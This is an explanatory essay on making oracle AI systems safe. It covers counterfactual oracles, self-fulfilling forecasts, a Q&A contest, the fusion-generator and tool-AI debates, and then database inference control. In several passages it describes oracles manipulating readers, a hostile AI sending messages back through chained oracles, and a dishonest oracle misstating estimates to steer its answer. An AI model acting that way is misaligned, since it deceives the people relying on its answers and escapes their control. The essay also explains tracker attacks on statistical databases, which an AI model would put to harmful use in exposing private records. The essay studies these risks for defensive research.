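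Because of the erasure, the answer cannot affect the outcome in any case where the score counts. An answer that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would earn nothing, because people read answers only when the reward is already fixed at zero. Everitt and colleagues also conclude from their diagrams that the system can influence the world when people read its answer, but has an incentive to do so only when nobody reads it.

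The protection depends on the details of the set-up. The automatic judge must be impossible to manipulate, because it still reads the erased answers. Questions must be precise enough for a machine to score without help. Somebody must also produce the outcome after an answer is erased. As Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment in that case. If the one answer in 100 that people don't read is scored badly, the 99 they do read will be poor too.

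Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment in which they trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, so it was rewarded for predicting profits in a world without its forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. For example, it correctly predicted that one company would earn 6 if left alone, but the company earned 7.8 after the forecast was published. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

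The counterfactual oracle gives the startup a 0.4 chance of success. Reading this discourages the founder and her investors, and the chance falls to about 0.31. The oracle has not lied to or manipulated anyone, but its answer is wrong by the time the founder can use it.

Heitzig thinks this is a defect in the question itself. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. Armstrong and O'Rourke could reply that the premise is true in the erased cases, which do sometimes happen, but the founder who has read the number knows that hers isn't one of them. How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the answer. An answer about next year's wheat harvest will be nearly as good after publication as before, while the objection matters most for startups, banks and elections.

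The founder might correct for the error by asking again, this time for the chance given that everyone has read 0.40. The oracle answers 0.31. Publishing that number changes the chance too, so she asks again. The answers continue through 0.23 and 0.17 and settle at 0.10. Nobody chose this forecast, and it is the worst of the three self-consistent ones, but the founder reached it because she started below 0.8. If the chance without any announcement had been 0.81, the same procedure would have climbed towards 0.90.

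### Treating an answer as an intervention

Scientist AI handles the problem with a different kind of question. Heitzig describes how Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities, to treat its own published answer as something set from outside. The question becomes "How likely is success if the system announces 0.4?" In the notation of causal reasoning this is

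g(p) = P(success | do(announce p))

The "do" matters because a forecast is normally evidence as well as a cause. If a good forecaster announces 0.9, that suggests the startup was already promising. If someone simply sets the announcement to 0.9, it doesn't, and only the effect of the announcement remains. The question now has a single right answer, 0.31 for an announcement of 0.4, and the Predictor never has to search for a number that will be correct once announced. This helps with restricting questions, because a screener can require people to state the announcement in the question instead of refusing the subject.

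In this design, the Scaffold determines what to tell the founder. It is ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and releases or withholds its results. Bengio and colleagues require the code to follow explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. According to Heitzig, their criteria for choosing among several self-consistent answers include measures of calibration, the remaining gap between p and g(p), and a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

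For the startup, the gap between p and g(p) is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it can't be used to choose among them. The preference for less harm can, but only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. If the harm is the startup failing, the Scaffold should announce 0.9. If the harm is investors losing their savings, the answer is less clear, because announcing 0.9 attracts more savings, which are lost one time in ten.

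The guardrail in the 2026 design raises the same issue, because it withholds any answer that would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be with no prediction. The design is meant for far graver harms than a failed company, but the arithmetic is the same. With no prediction, the odds of failure are 3 to 2. Announcing a 0.1 chance of success makes them 9 to 1, six times as high, so a strict guardrail would block it. Announcing 0.9 makes them 1 to 9, and the guardrail would let it through. The rule would then steer the startup towards success. Everyone may well want that, but it is still a decision about the founder's future, made by the people who wrote the criteria. Because the criteria are in writing, others, including the founder's competitors, can at least object to the decision.

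### Answering with a set of numbers

Heitzig wants to remove the decision altogether. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one, and a fixed rule determines the set.

The rule has to allow for what readers do with a set. Someone who hears "between 0.2 and 0.3" may settle on 0.2 and act on that. So Heitzig asks for a set C that is exactly the collection of outcomes that can follow when readers adopt some part of it:

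C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the probability that results when readers take C′ as the answer. Every number in such a set is the probability that results from some reading of the set, and no reading results in a probability outside it. Many sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must report the smallest.

A smallest such set always exists, by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski. A set is closed if every reaction to any part of it is also in the set. The whole range from 0 to 1 is closed, and the overlap of any collection of closed sets is closed too, so the overlap of all closed sets is the smallest closed set. Every number in it is a reaction to some part of it, because removing any numbers that weren't would leave a smaller closed set. It can't be empty, because saying nothing also has an effect. For the startup that effect is 0.4, so 0.4 always belongs to the set.

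The oracle can build the answer from there. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31 to the set. Readers may now accept 0.31 alone, which leads to 0.23, or both numbers, which leads to 0.27. The oracle adds 0.23 and 0.27 and repeats the process. In the worked example, Heitzig assumes that a wide answer unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, and scattered points up to 0.40.

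That would be awkward to tell an investor, so he also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals. For the startup, this gives the interval from 0.10, the chance if nothing is announced, to 0.40, where repeated asking ends. If the oracle publishes that interval, his formula puts the resulting chance at about 0.22, which is inside it. He proves that the interval always has this form if g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and if the reaction to a published range always lies within the range of reactions to its individual numbers. His example breaks the last condition for some narrow ranges, but the interval is still the same.

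Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the construction starts at 0.4 and never reaches them. The founder therefore wouldn't learn that a confident forecast could have come true. Heitzig has a variant that includes every self-consistent number, and for the startup it gives 0.10 to 0.90. By his formula, publishing that range leaves her with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if the oracle had refused to answer.

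Heitzig acknowledges that people must still choose between the cautious version and the inclusive one. They make that choice once, in advance, for all questions, which is a real improvement on leaving it to the oracle each time. The reaction function is a weaker point. To build the set, the oracle must estimate what would follow from many possible announcements, but only the estimate for the published one can be checked against an outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. A dishonest oracle could exploit it by misstating the reaction to 0.31, which would move the end of the interval without that estimate ever being tested. His safeguard is to train the estimating network on accuracy alone, with no learning signal from the search's choice of set. Like Scientist AI, this addresses where a dishonest motive might come from, and the guarantee is about as strong as the argument for that programme.

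### A contest for safe and useful questions

One participant in the LessWrong thread on safe questions complained that the request for them made little sense by itself. Risk depends on the oracle's design, its goals, what it knows, how people confine it and what they do with its answers, so a question that is safe for one system may be unsafe for another. Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) avoided this problem by specifying two designs in advance. Entrants had to write a question for either a counterfactual oracle or a "low-bandwidth" one, which chooses from a short list of answers.

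Armstrong offered $350 for the best question of each type and another $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants posted their suggestions publicly by the end of August 2019, and anybody could criticise them. After seeing some early entries, he also required each one to state how long the oracle's run would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle could run only once in that time and had to receive its reward before that time was up.

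His own example shows how much work it can take to set up a question. Someone choosing among a million AI safety projects can't just ask a counterfactual oracle which is best, because if the answer is erased, nobody funds the project and there is no result to score. So the funder promises that after an erasure they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. Any team might be funded, so the oracle has a reason to judge them all properly.

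*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) gave the counterfactual prize to Wei Dai. Armstrong wrote that the best entries had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In one entry of this kind, the oracle predicts the most highly rated posts on a research forum over some future period, as they would be if nobody saw its prediction. If the prediction is erased, the forum carries on as usual and a program measures how closely the predicted posts match the real ones. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts and get the ideas early. The appeal is that the oracle only imitates what humans would have written, so its answers should be no stranger than theirs.

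Another entry proposed having the oracle predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and having a machine carry out the recommendation. Because the committee could recommend asking the oracle more questions, this would turn the oracle into an agent, as a user's software can do with any good predictor. Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle, Wei Dai for proposing that it predict crime and William_S for proposing that it criticise plans.

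A critic of the forum entry asked what would happen if, in the world without the prediction, another AI wrote some of the winning posts to manipulate people. The counterfactual oracle would reproduce those posts. The entrant suggested predicting posts on a private forum within one research team, which reduces the danger but also the number of ideas.

The user evhub proposed nesting the questions. After an erasure, a human would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program would compare that answer with the oracle's own. A commenter worried that the oracle might slant its help to make the human's final answer easier to predict. The reply was that an oracle optimizing only its score on the current question would gain nothing by doing this, while one optimizing for more would be dangerous even without nesting. Armstrong gave $50 each to evhub for the idea and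 to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for his criticism of it.

The largest consolation prize, $150, went to a user called cousin_it, who found a flaw that affects every counterfactual oracle with long answers. Suppose the operators promise that after an erasure they will wait a week and write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts the message, and they can read next week's discoveries now. If the message may itself quote a prediction from a week further on, and so on in a chain, news can travel back from decades ahead. But if a hostile AI takes over in one of those futures, it can write the message, and the oracle will honestly deliver it to people who could still have prevented the takeover. (A participant pointed out that the AI would have to care about a world other than its own, one in which the erasure didn't happen.)

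Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A broader rule came out of the discussion. After an erasure, people should stop using oracles for the period the lost forecast was meant to cover, and should insure against the expense. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within the forecast period can still write the message. The rule also has to bind everyone who owns an oracle, and cousin_it remarked of an earlier version that people would be tempted to bend it to get more power.

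## Harmless requests for plans and designs that return something dangerous

Counterfactual oracles and self-consistent answers are ways of handling forecasts. But many people would rather ask an oracle how to do something, and the answer is a plan or a design. Even if the person asking means no harm and the design works exactly as promised, it can do great damage once people use it.

### Why a method is riskier than a forecast

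Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that asking an oracle to solve problems is riskier than asking it for predictions, because knowing a method is more dangerous than knowing a consequence. For example, someone who asks what would happen to bread prices if a wheat fungus reached Kansas doesn't learn how to spread the fungus, but someone who asks how to destroy the Kansas wheat crop learns how to do it.

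The weak point of the argument is that an asker can solve a problem with a series of predictions, much as a user's software could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once wrote out the procedure as a few lines of code, which Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) reprints. The program takes each possible action, predicts its outcome, scores the outcome by how well it suits the user, and reports the action with the highest score:

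plan = the action a that maximises U(F(a))

Here F(a) is the predicted outcome and U is the score. Only F needs an oracle, and every question to the oracle has the form "What would happen if...?" A chemist who may not ask for a stronger glue could ask how strong each of 10,000 mixtures would be and pick the strongest.

Asking about every version of a plan quickly becomes impractical as plans get more complicated. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each has 10²⁰ versions, though 200 questions are enough if the asker can judge each step separately. As Yudkowsky points out, Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and much of the skill in planning lies in deciding which possibilities to look at. A ban on problems therefore holds back people who don't know where to look, unless the oracle will also predict what an expert would try next. Its main benefit may be that a determined asker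 has to ask more questions, which gives a screener more chances to notice.

### The fusion power generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, presents a hypothetical request that, unlike one to destroy a wheat crop, shows no obvious sign of danger. A man asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language models of the time, for a cheap, simple fusion generator he can build in his garage to power his house. GPT-N produces a design. He builds it, it works, and he puts the plans online. Soon much of the world has cheap, clean power.

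The person who requests the design never thinks to ask GPT-N whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would say yes, but it has no reason to bring this up unasked. Once the plans are in wide use, other people eventually work out how to convert the design, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

A screener would have had no grounds for refusing the man's question, and his intentions were good. The AI wasn't scheming either, since it would have answered honestly if he had asked whether the design could help someone build a bomb. He didn't think to ask, and no list of permitted questions can make somebody think of a question. Even a screener who read the finished design before releasing it would have seen a working generator, unless she happened to wonder about bombs. A blacklist that covered nuclear weapons could even do harm, because it would allow the request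 for a generator and refuse the question about the bomb.

It is also too late to correct the mistake once the AI has shared the plans. Some people hope to make AI safer by limiting it to actions that can be undone, but Wentworth replies that sharing information can't be undone, and an AI that shares no information is not much use.

One reader suggested keeping such a system secret and letting only its designers use it. Wentworth agreed that restricting access was necessary, because an AI that can design warheads to be built in a garage will do so for anyone who asks. But he said it wasn't sufficient, because a small group of careful people trying to help the world could ask for the same generator and overlook the same question. Vetting users for malice would not have excluded the user in this example.

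Readers also doubted the physics. One argued that a bomb-maker with a design would still have to get hold of materials and would use enough electricity to attract the authorities. He thought engineered pathogens were a much easier route to a weapon of mass destruction. That is a fair criticism of the example, but a request for a harmless-looking biological tool could go wrong in the same way.

One reader objected that a system trained to imitate human writing would be about as careful as a typical human, but also saw the flaw in this argument. Suppose that every easy fusion design can be turned into a bomb, and that 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet. The other 1% write articles that begin "To make a fusion reactor...". A system asked to continue that opening will imitate the 1%, because nobody else wrote such an article. The same problem could affect the contest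 entries that had an oracle predict what human researchers would write.

### Who should notice the danger

The sharpest criticism came from a sceptic who thought the scenario proved something obvious, since nothing is inherently safe and nobody gives a knife to a baby. He wanted an argument that the risk was large enough to be worth working on.

Wentworth answered with a story about a bomber whose landing gear and flaps had identical levers side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear. Putting a small rubber wheel on one of the levers solved the problem, which better pilots wouldn't have done. He compared each safety problem to a roll of the dice. A system's designers roll once if they deal with the problem themselves, but if they leave it to the users, every use is another roll, and some will come out badly. This matters more for AI than for levers, because people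 will want to use powerful AI on problems too complicated for them to understand, where they are least likely to know what could go wrong.

The sceptic accepted the point but thought it too strong, because people have been getting better at avoiding accidents for centuries, and if the danger falls fast enough, the total risk stays small however many years pass. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 in the first year. If it stays at 0.1, the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is e⁻⁵, which is less than 1%. If it halves every year, the total for all future years is only 0.2, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e⁻⁰·², about 82%. But if the number of requests doubles each year, the danger per request has to fall by three quarters each year for the expected number of catastrophes to halve. Past improvements in safety also came largely from learning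 from accidents, and an accident with a warhead built in a garage could kill many people before anyone learned from it.

Several readers suggested ways to catch the danger before the plans spread. The simplest is to ask a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans would be a good idea, which doesn't require the asker to think of bombs. This would probably have worked in Wentworth's scenario, because GPT-N had the information about the bomb and would have included it in its answer. Asking takes almost no effort, so any sensible operator should do it.

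It works less well when people can't tell whether to believe the reply. If the AI says the design is safe and gives reasons that nobody can evaluate, asking the right question hasn't helped. If it says the design can be turned into a bomb and explains how, a physicist can check. So a warning is worth much more than a reassurance, as with the theorem-proving box, where a proof settled the matter and the absence of one settled very little. (The explanation is also a recipe for a bomb, so it matters who reads it.)

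Others proposed training an AI to suggest the questions people should be asking. Wentworth thought this would fail for several reasons, each enough by itself. People who couldn't judge the answers couldn't judge the questions well either. Training would reward questions that seemed good to the people rating them. And people couldn't rely on trial and error, because acting just once on malicious advice might leave them no chance to correct the mistake.

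Wentworth would rather have the AI check whether its answers are safe, like a table saw that stops when the blade touches skin. But every plan has an enormous number of effects, so an AI has to know what people care about to volunteer the right warnings. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that would free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. An AI that didn't know people valued music might not list this effect, and it would never finish if it tried to list them all. An AI could learn what people value, but one commenter warned that it might then optimise an imperfect version of those values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the people it was serving.

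The same commenter preferred a system that acts only when it believes the user both wants something and understands what it would lead to. It would talk to the man about garage fusion until he clearly understood its consequences for society and approved of them. This might have prevented the disaster if the AI had known about the bomb. But the method requires the long conversations that the Oxford authors told operators to avoid, and the man's approval wouldn't mean his neighbours agreed.

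Another critic pointed out that the story hardly needs an AI, since a human inventor could spend years on the same generator and make the same mistake. He suggested ordinary remedies, such as compulsory courses for inventors, structured interviews, and teams that look for side effects. He expected these to reduce the problem but not solve it, and said that no AI could completely solve it either, because no AI knows everything. Wentworth largely agreed that the AI wasn't essential. His concern was that as a system gets better at designing things people can't understand, it must get equally good at noticing subtle problems with them.

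### The refrigerant that met every demand

Something like this has already happened without an AI. In the 1920s, household refrigerators used poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. In 1928, the engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, set out to find a replacement that was non-toxic, non-flammable and stable. They soon chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) later sold as Freon. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle.

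The gas was so stable that it lasted about a century in the air, which gave it time to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off its chlorine atoms, and these destroy ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, and governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons.

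A committee reviewing Midgley's request in 1928 would probably have praised its attention to safety. Two of the three demands protected the customer, and it was the third that caused the trouble. It's also hard to see who could have raised the objection. Scientists knew that the ozone layer existed, but Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight maintains it only in 1930, and nobody then knew that chlorine could destroy it. Even in 1973, James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. (Midgley's other famous product, leaded petrol, is a different case, because doctors warned about the lead from the start.)

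When manufacturers looked for substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, they wanted chemicals that would not harm the ozone layer. One family they chose, the hydrofluorocarbons, contains no chlorine and does almost no damage to ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too.

The case shows that a careful request can have a terrible answer, but a single, famous case can't show how often this happens. It also gives some support to Wentworth's sceptic, because the harm built up slowly enough for scientists to find the cause and governments to act, and the ozone layer is recovering. A highly capable oracle might have done better than the chemists of 1928 if asked what the gas would do over the next hundred years. That favours using the best available AI to examine answers over having a committee examine questions.

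### Karnofsky's tool AI

People who use an oracle for plans usually expect to be the safeguard, since they can read a plan and decline to carry it out. Karnofsky made the best-known case for relying on this in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as an example. The program considers many routes, scores them and shows the best one, and the driver can accept it or ask for another. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, whereas an agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He thought a very capable AI could run as a tool, and that this would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than running it as an agent.

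Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle in a box, which he took to be an AI that has goals and that people hope to contain. The tool would have no goals. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong plan first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of leaving the choice of plan to a person with a request to "prevent human suffering". The AI finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a person using a tool would choose the second. But this works because nobody could mistake the bad plan for a good one. Anyone would have ranked the fusion generator first, despite its danger.

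Yudkowsky objected that the phrase "just make suggestions" hides most of the difficulty. Karnofsky's program would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking all of them, and explain the result, and all four steps were unsolved. Because no program can check every plan, the one it reports depends on which plans are easy for its search to generate, as well as on what the user asked for. The explanation may also be impossible to check. If the tool says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to confirm how the protein folds.

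A designer could require that the user understand the plan, but the program must then choose its words by their effect on the reader, which creates a new risk. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that, with 99.999% reliability, he will soon die of it and nothing can be done. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction that he would die correct.

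Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more formal version based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can pursue goals only about its own sensory input, so nobody could state the desired goal in its terms, and that its predictions come from a vast mixture of programs whose internal workings people can't understand.

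Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its map lets drivers judge its advice. Yudkowsky said that Google Maps was far simpler than a mind. He thought a better comparison was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest for recommending films, by blending 107 algorithms. He doubted that anyone could find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out. The exchange ended there, though the builders could have settled the question.

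Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had once thought it might be why so few experts worried about AI risk. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he hadn't seen AI researchers use the argument themselves. He had also learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. These methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. His doubts were mostly about whether anyone would manage to build a good tool, so they don't show that a good one would be dangerous.

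Wentworth's fusion generator example suggests that a good tool AI could be dangerous. In it, GPT-N behaves as Karnofsky wanted, producing a design and leaving the decision to a person. Wentworth concludes that a tool AI is as safe as its operator, like a table saw without an automatic stop.

### Are most powerful plans dangerous?

A later argument holds that the plans themselves are dangerous. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, with longer plans less likely to be drawn. He claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The usual reason given is that hard goals take a lot of money, energy and materials, and most ways of getting these don't respect other people. For example, stealing the money for a moon base may be easier than earning it.

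If this is right, it matters little whether the AI carries out its plans or only prints them. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* records a conversation in which John, evidently Wentworth, says that the problem comes from the difficulty of searching for a powerful plan, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI deciding and acting. An oracle that only writes out plans has to do the same search.

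However, no real system draws plans at random. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bensinger's post criticised treating a trained network as a random draw from all networks that perform well, because training strongly favours simple ones. Similarly, an AI that has learned from human engineering would tend to propose plans like those of human engineers, which rarely threaten human survival. This protects people less the further the goal lies beyond anything human engineers have done, and nobody knows what plans an AI would tend to propose for such goals.

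Difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous. Chess is very hard for people, but programmers specified a safe search for good moves long ago. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard, and proving it wouldn't require controlling anything outside mathematics. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard too, but it involves many other people. One commenter under *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* therefore suggested selecting an AI's outputs for their scientific value, without regard to what would happen when people used them. The reply was that it is hard to confine an AI's optimisation to such a narrow domain, as a chess program's search is confined to chess. Critics also ask why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or twice that level, and Bensinger's thought experiment doesn't provide a threshold.

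Bensinger's argument is most convincing for broad requests that specify only a goal. Each further condition rules out some plans. If the conditions restrict the means as well as the end, they should rule out many of the dangerous plans.

### Which limits on requests help

The Oxford advice to ask specific questions, with answers that people can reverse and understand, therefore has some value for plans and designs. But Midgley's request and the request for a garage generator were both specific. A specific request makes the oracle less likely to return something nobody wanted. It gives much less protection when the oracle returns exactly what people wanted and that thing has a dangerous property they didn't know about.

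If a reversible answer had been required, the man could have built one generator, kept the plans private and shown them to a few physicists before anyone else. That would have given somebody time to realize that the design could be turned into a bomb. Running the generator for ten years would not have revealed the danger, because it works perfectly as a generator. A trial of CFCs in ten thousand kitchens would also have gone well. Trials catch harms that appear quickly, at small scale and in the place where people are looking.

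Requiring that engineers can explain what every part of a design does gives them a better chance of noticing what else the parts could do. Of the three limits, this would probably help most with the fusion generator. It also gives up the most, because it rules out designs that people can't understand, and Wentworth expects those to be the main reason for building powerful AI. An operator could apply the limit to a reactor and not to a better bicycle pump, but would need to know in advance which designs are dangerous.

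Midgley's colleagues understood their refrigerant about as well as any chemists of their time could, but they knew too little about the upper atmosphere, which nobody designing a refrigerator had any reason to study.

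## What statistical databases showed about refusing queries

The garage generator and the refrigerant each came from a single request. Harmless requests can also add up to a forbidden one, a problem computer scientists have studied in databases since the 1970s. A hospital or a tax office holds records about individuals, and researchers want figures about groups, such as how many men over forty have diabetes. The database should answer these questions correctly without revealing anything about any one person.

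Inference control means stopping people from deducing protected facts from permitted answers. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguish it from access control, which determines who may read which records. Access control doesn't prevent these deductions because a researcher can make them without reading any record. It also doesn't account for what the system has already given out, an objection that *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) raised against even sophisticated access controls.

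*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) shows how an attacker can learn a patient's diagnosis from two counts. Suppose the attacker knows that Mr X is 42 and works for a company called ABC. The attacker asks how many male patients in the hospital database are 42 and work for ABC, and the answer is 1. The attacker then asks how many male patients are 42, work for ABC and have schizophrenia. An answer of 1 reveals that Mr X has schizophrenia, and an answer of 0 reveals that he doesn't, which was also confidential.

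Careless publication can also expose individuals without an attacker. In 1963 the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The list divided them into more than two dozen categories, then by specialty and area, which let readers identify individual doctors.

### Refusing to answer about small groups

An obvious remedy is to refuse any query that covers too few people. For example, a database might give the total salary of any group of two to eight people in a department of ten. The upper limit is necessary because someone could otherwise subtract the total for nine people from the total for all ten to find the tenth person's salary.

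The department has five professors, four men and one woman. A query for the woman's salary covers one person, so the database refuses it. But it answers queries for the total salary of all five professors, which is $500,000, and of the four men, which is $380,000, because both groups are within the limits. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's salary, $120,000.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, call the description "male professor" an individual tracker because it helps the asker track down one person. They credit the idea to Jan Schlörer and contribute a more powerful version, the general tracker. The asker needs a new individual tracker for each target, but a single general tracker works against everyone in the database. A description can serve as a general tracker if the number of people it fits is at least twice the minimum group size and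 at most the size of the database less twice that minimum. With ten staff and a minimum of two, that means four to six people, so "professor" qualifies.

Suppose now that the asker wants the salary of the department's only caretaker, and that the five staff who aren't professors earn 300 between them. He asks for the total salary of everyone who is a professor or the caretaker, which is 540 for six people. Then he asks for the total for everyone who is not a professor or is the caretaker, which is 300 for five people. Together, the two groups count the caretaker twice and the other nine staff once. The two totals add up to 840, but the whole department earns 800, so the extra 40 is the caretaker's salary. A few queries of the same form would expose the salary of anyone else the asker could describe.

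Stricter limits help little. If the database answers only about groups of four, five or six people, no general tracker exists, but the same subtraction still exposes the woman, because the five professors and the four male professors are both permitted groups. Allowing only groups of exactly five would stop it, but would make the database nearly useless. Denning and her colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever the minimum group size is no more than a quarter of the database and people fall into enough distinguishable classes. A pair of trackers can work with a minimum of up to a third.

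Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients in a medical database. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could therefore find an individual tracker within 2¹⁰, or 1,024, queries. Schlörer also calculated that if every value of a characteristic is equally common, often more than 99% of the groups an asker could describe would serve as general trackers, so the asker could find one by guessing. A database of more varied people is more useful to researchers, but also more likely to have a tracker.

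Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't both give exact figures for any group an asker describes and keep every individual's data completely secret.

### Checking each query against the earlier ones

The tracker succeeds because the database judges each query alone. Under query auditing, the database instead decides whether to answer a query by considering it together with all the earlier ones. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) worked out a practical way to do this in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*.

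For sums, the auditor (the program that decides whether to answer) uses school algebra. It treats each answered query as an equation with the salaries as unknowns. If the professors' salaries are a, b, c, d and e, the first answer gives a + b + c + d + e = 500, and answering the second query, about the men, would give a + b + c + d = 380. The auditor refuses a query if adding and subtracting the equations would isolate a single unknown. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves e, so the auditor refuses the second query.

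The auditor only needs to store queries whose totals can't be worked out from earlier totals, because the others reveal nothing new. For ten staff, at most nine independent equations can exist without exposing anyone, so the auditor never has to store more than nine, even after a million queries.

The answers people can get then depend on who asks first. Someone who asks about the professors and then the men will get only the first total. If a colleague had already asked about the men, the database would have refused the query about the professors. The database's owners might try to choose the most useful answers overall, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that finding the largest safe amount of information is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

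Their scheme also assumed that the data never change. If the department publishes its total salary bill in May, hires one person and publishes the total again in June, the difference is the newcomer's salary, even though neither total reveals it alone. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) explains that the original scheme prohibited updates because they would require infinite time and storage. Others considered the scheme, later known as Audit Expert, suitable only for small databases when it checked queries as they arrived.

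Yes-or-no data are harder still. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives a neat example. Let x, y, z and w be 1 for each person who has some illness and 0 for each who doesn't. The database has answered three queries:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If these were salaries, the answers would be safe, because infinitely many combinations of numbers fit them. But each diagnosis is either 0 or 1. If z were 0, x and y would both be 1 and w would have to be −1, which is impossible. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1. Three harmless-looking counts reveal all four people's diagnoses, and an auditor that only added and subtracted equations would not have noticed.

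Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that checking whether a database's answers reveal who is sick is, in general, coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that avoids impossibly long calculations on some large databases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The paper also gives a quick test, which allows a query only if every sick person can be paired with a healthy person who appears in exactly the same queries. If the two swapped conditions, every answer would stay the same, so the answers can't reveal who is sick. The test sometimes refuses a safe query.

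Even a perfect check has to assume something about what the asker knows. Adam and Wortmann describe auditors that keep a record of the answers given to each user. If one person asks about the professors and a friend asks about the men, neither record shows a problem, but the two can subtract one total from the other. The database's owners could keep a single record for everybody, but then one user could use up all the safe queries. A shared record also doesn't include what people learn elsewhere. If the database gives the total salary of two people, each of them can subtract their own salary to find the other's.

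### What a refusal gives away

The auditors described so far refuse a query when answering it would expose somebody. Refusing can be less safe than it seems, because the asker can reason from the refusal itself.

Suppose a database holds three salaries, A, B and C, and has reported that the largest is 9. Someone then asks for the larger of A and B. If that is also 9, answering is harmless, because C could be anything up to 9 and the asker can't tell whether A or B is the highest. If it is less than 9, answering would show that C is 9. An auditor that checks the true answer before deciding whether to refuse will refuse only when C is 9, so an asker who knows how the auditor works learns C's salary from the refusal.

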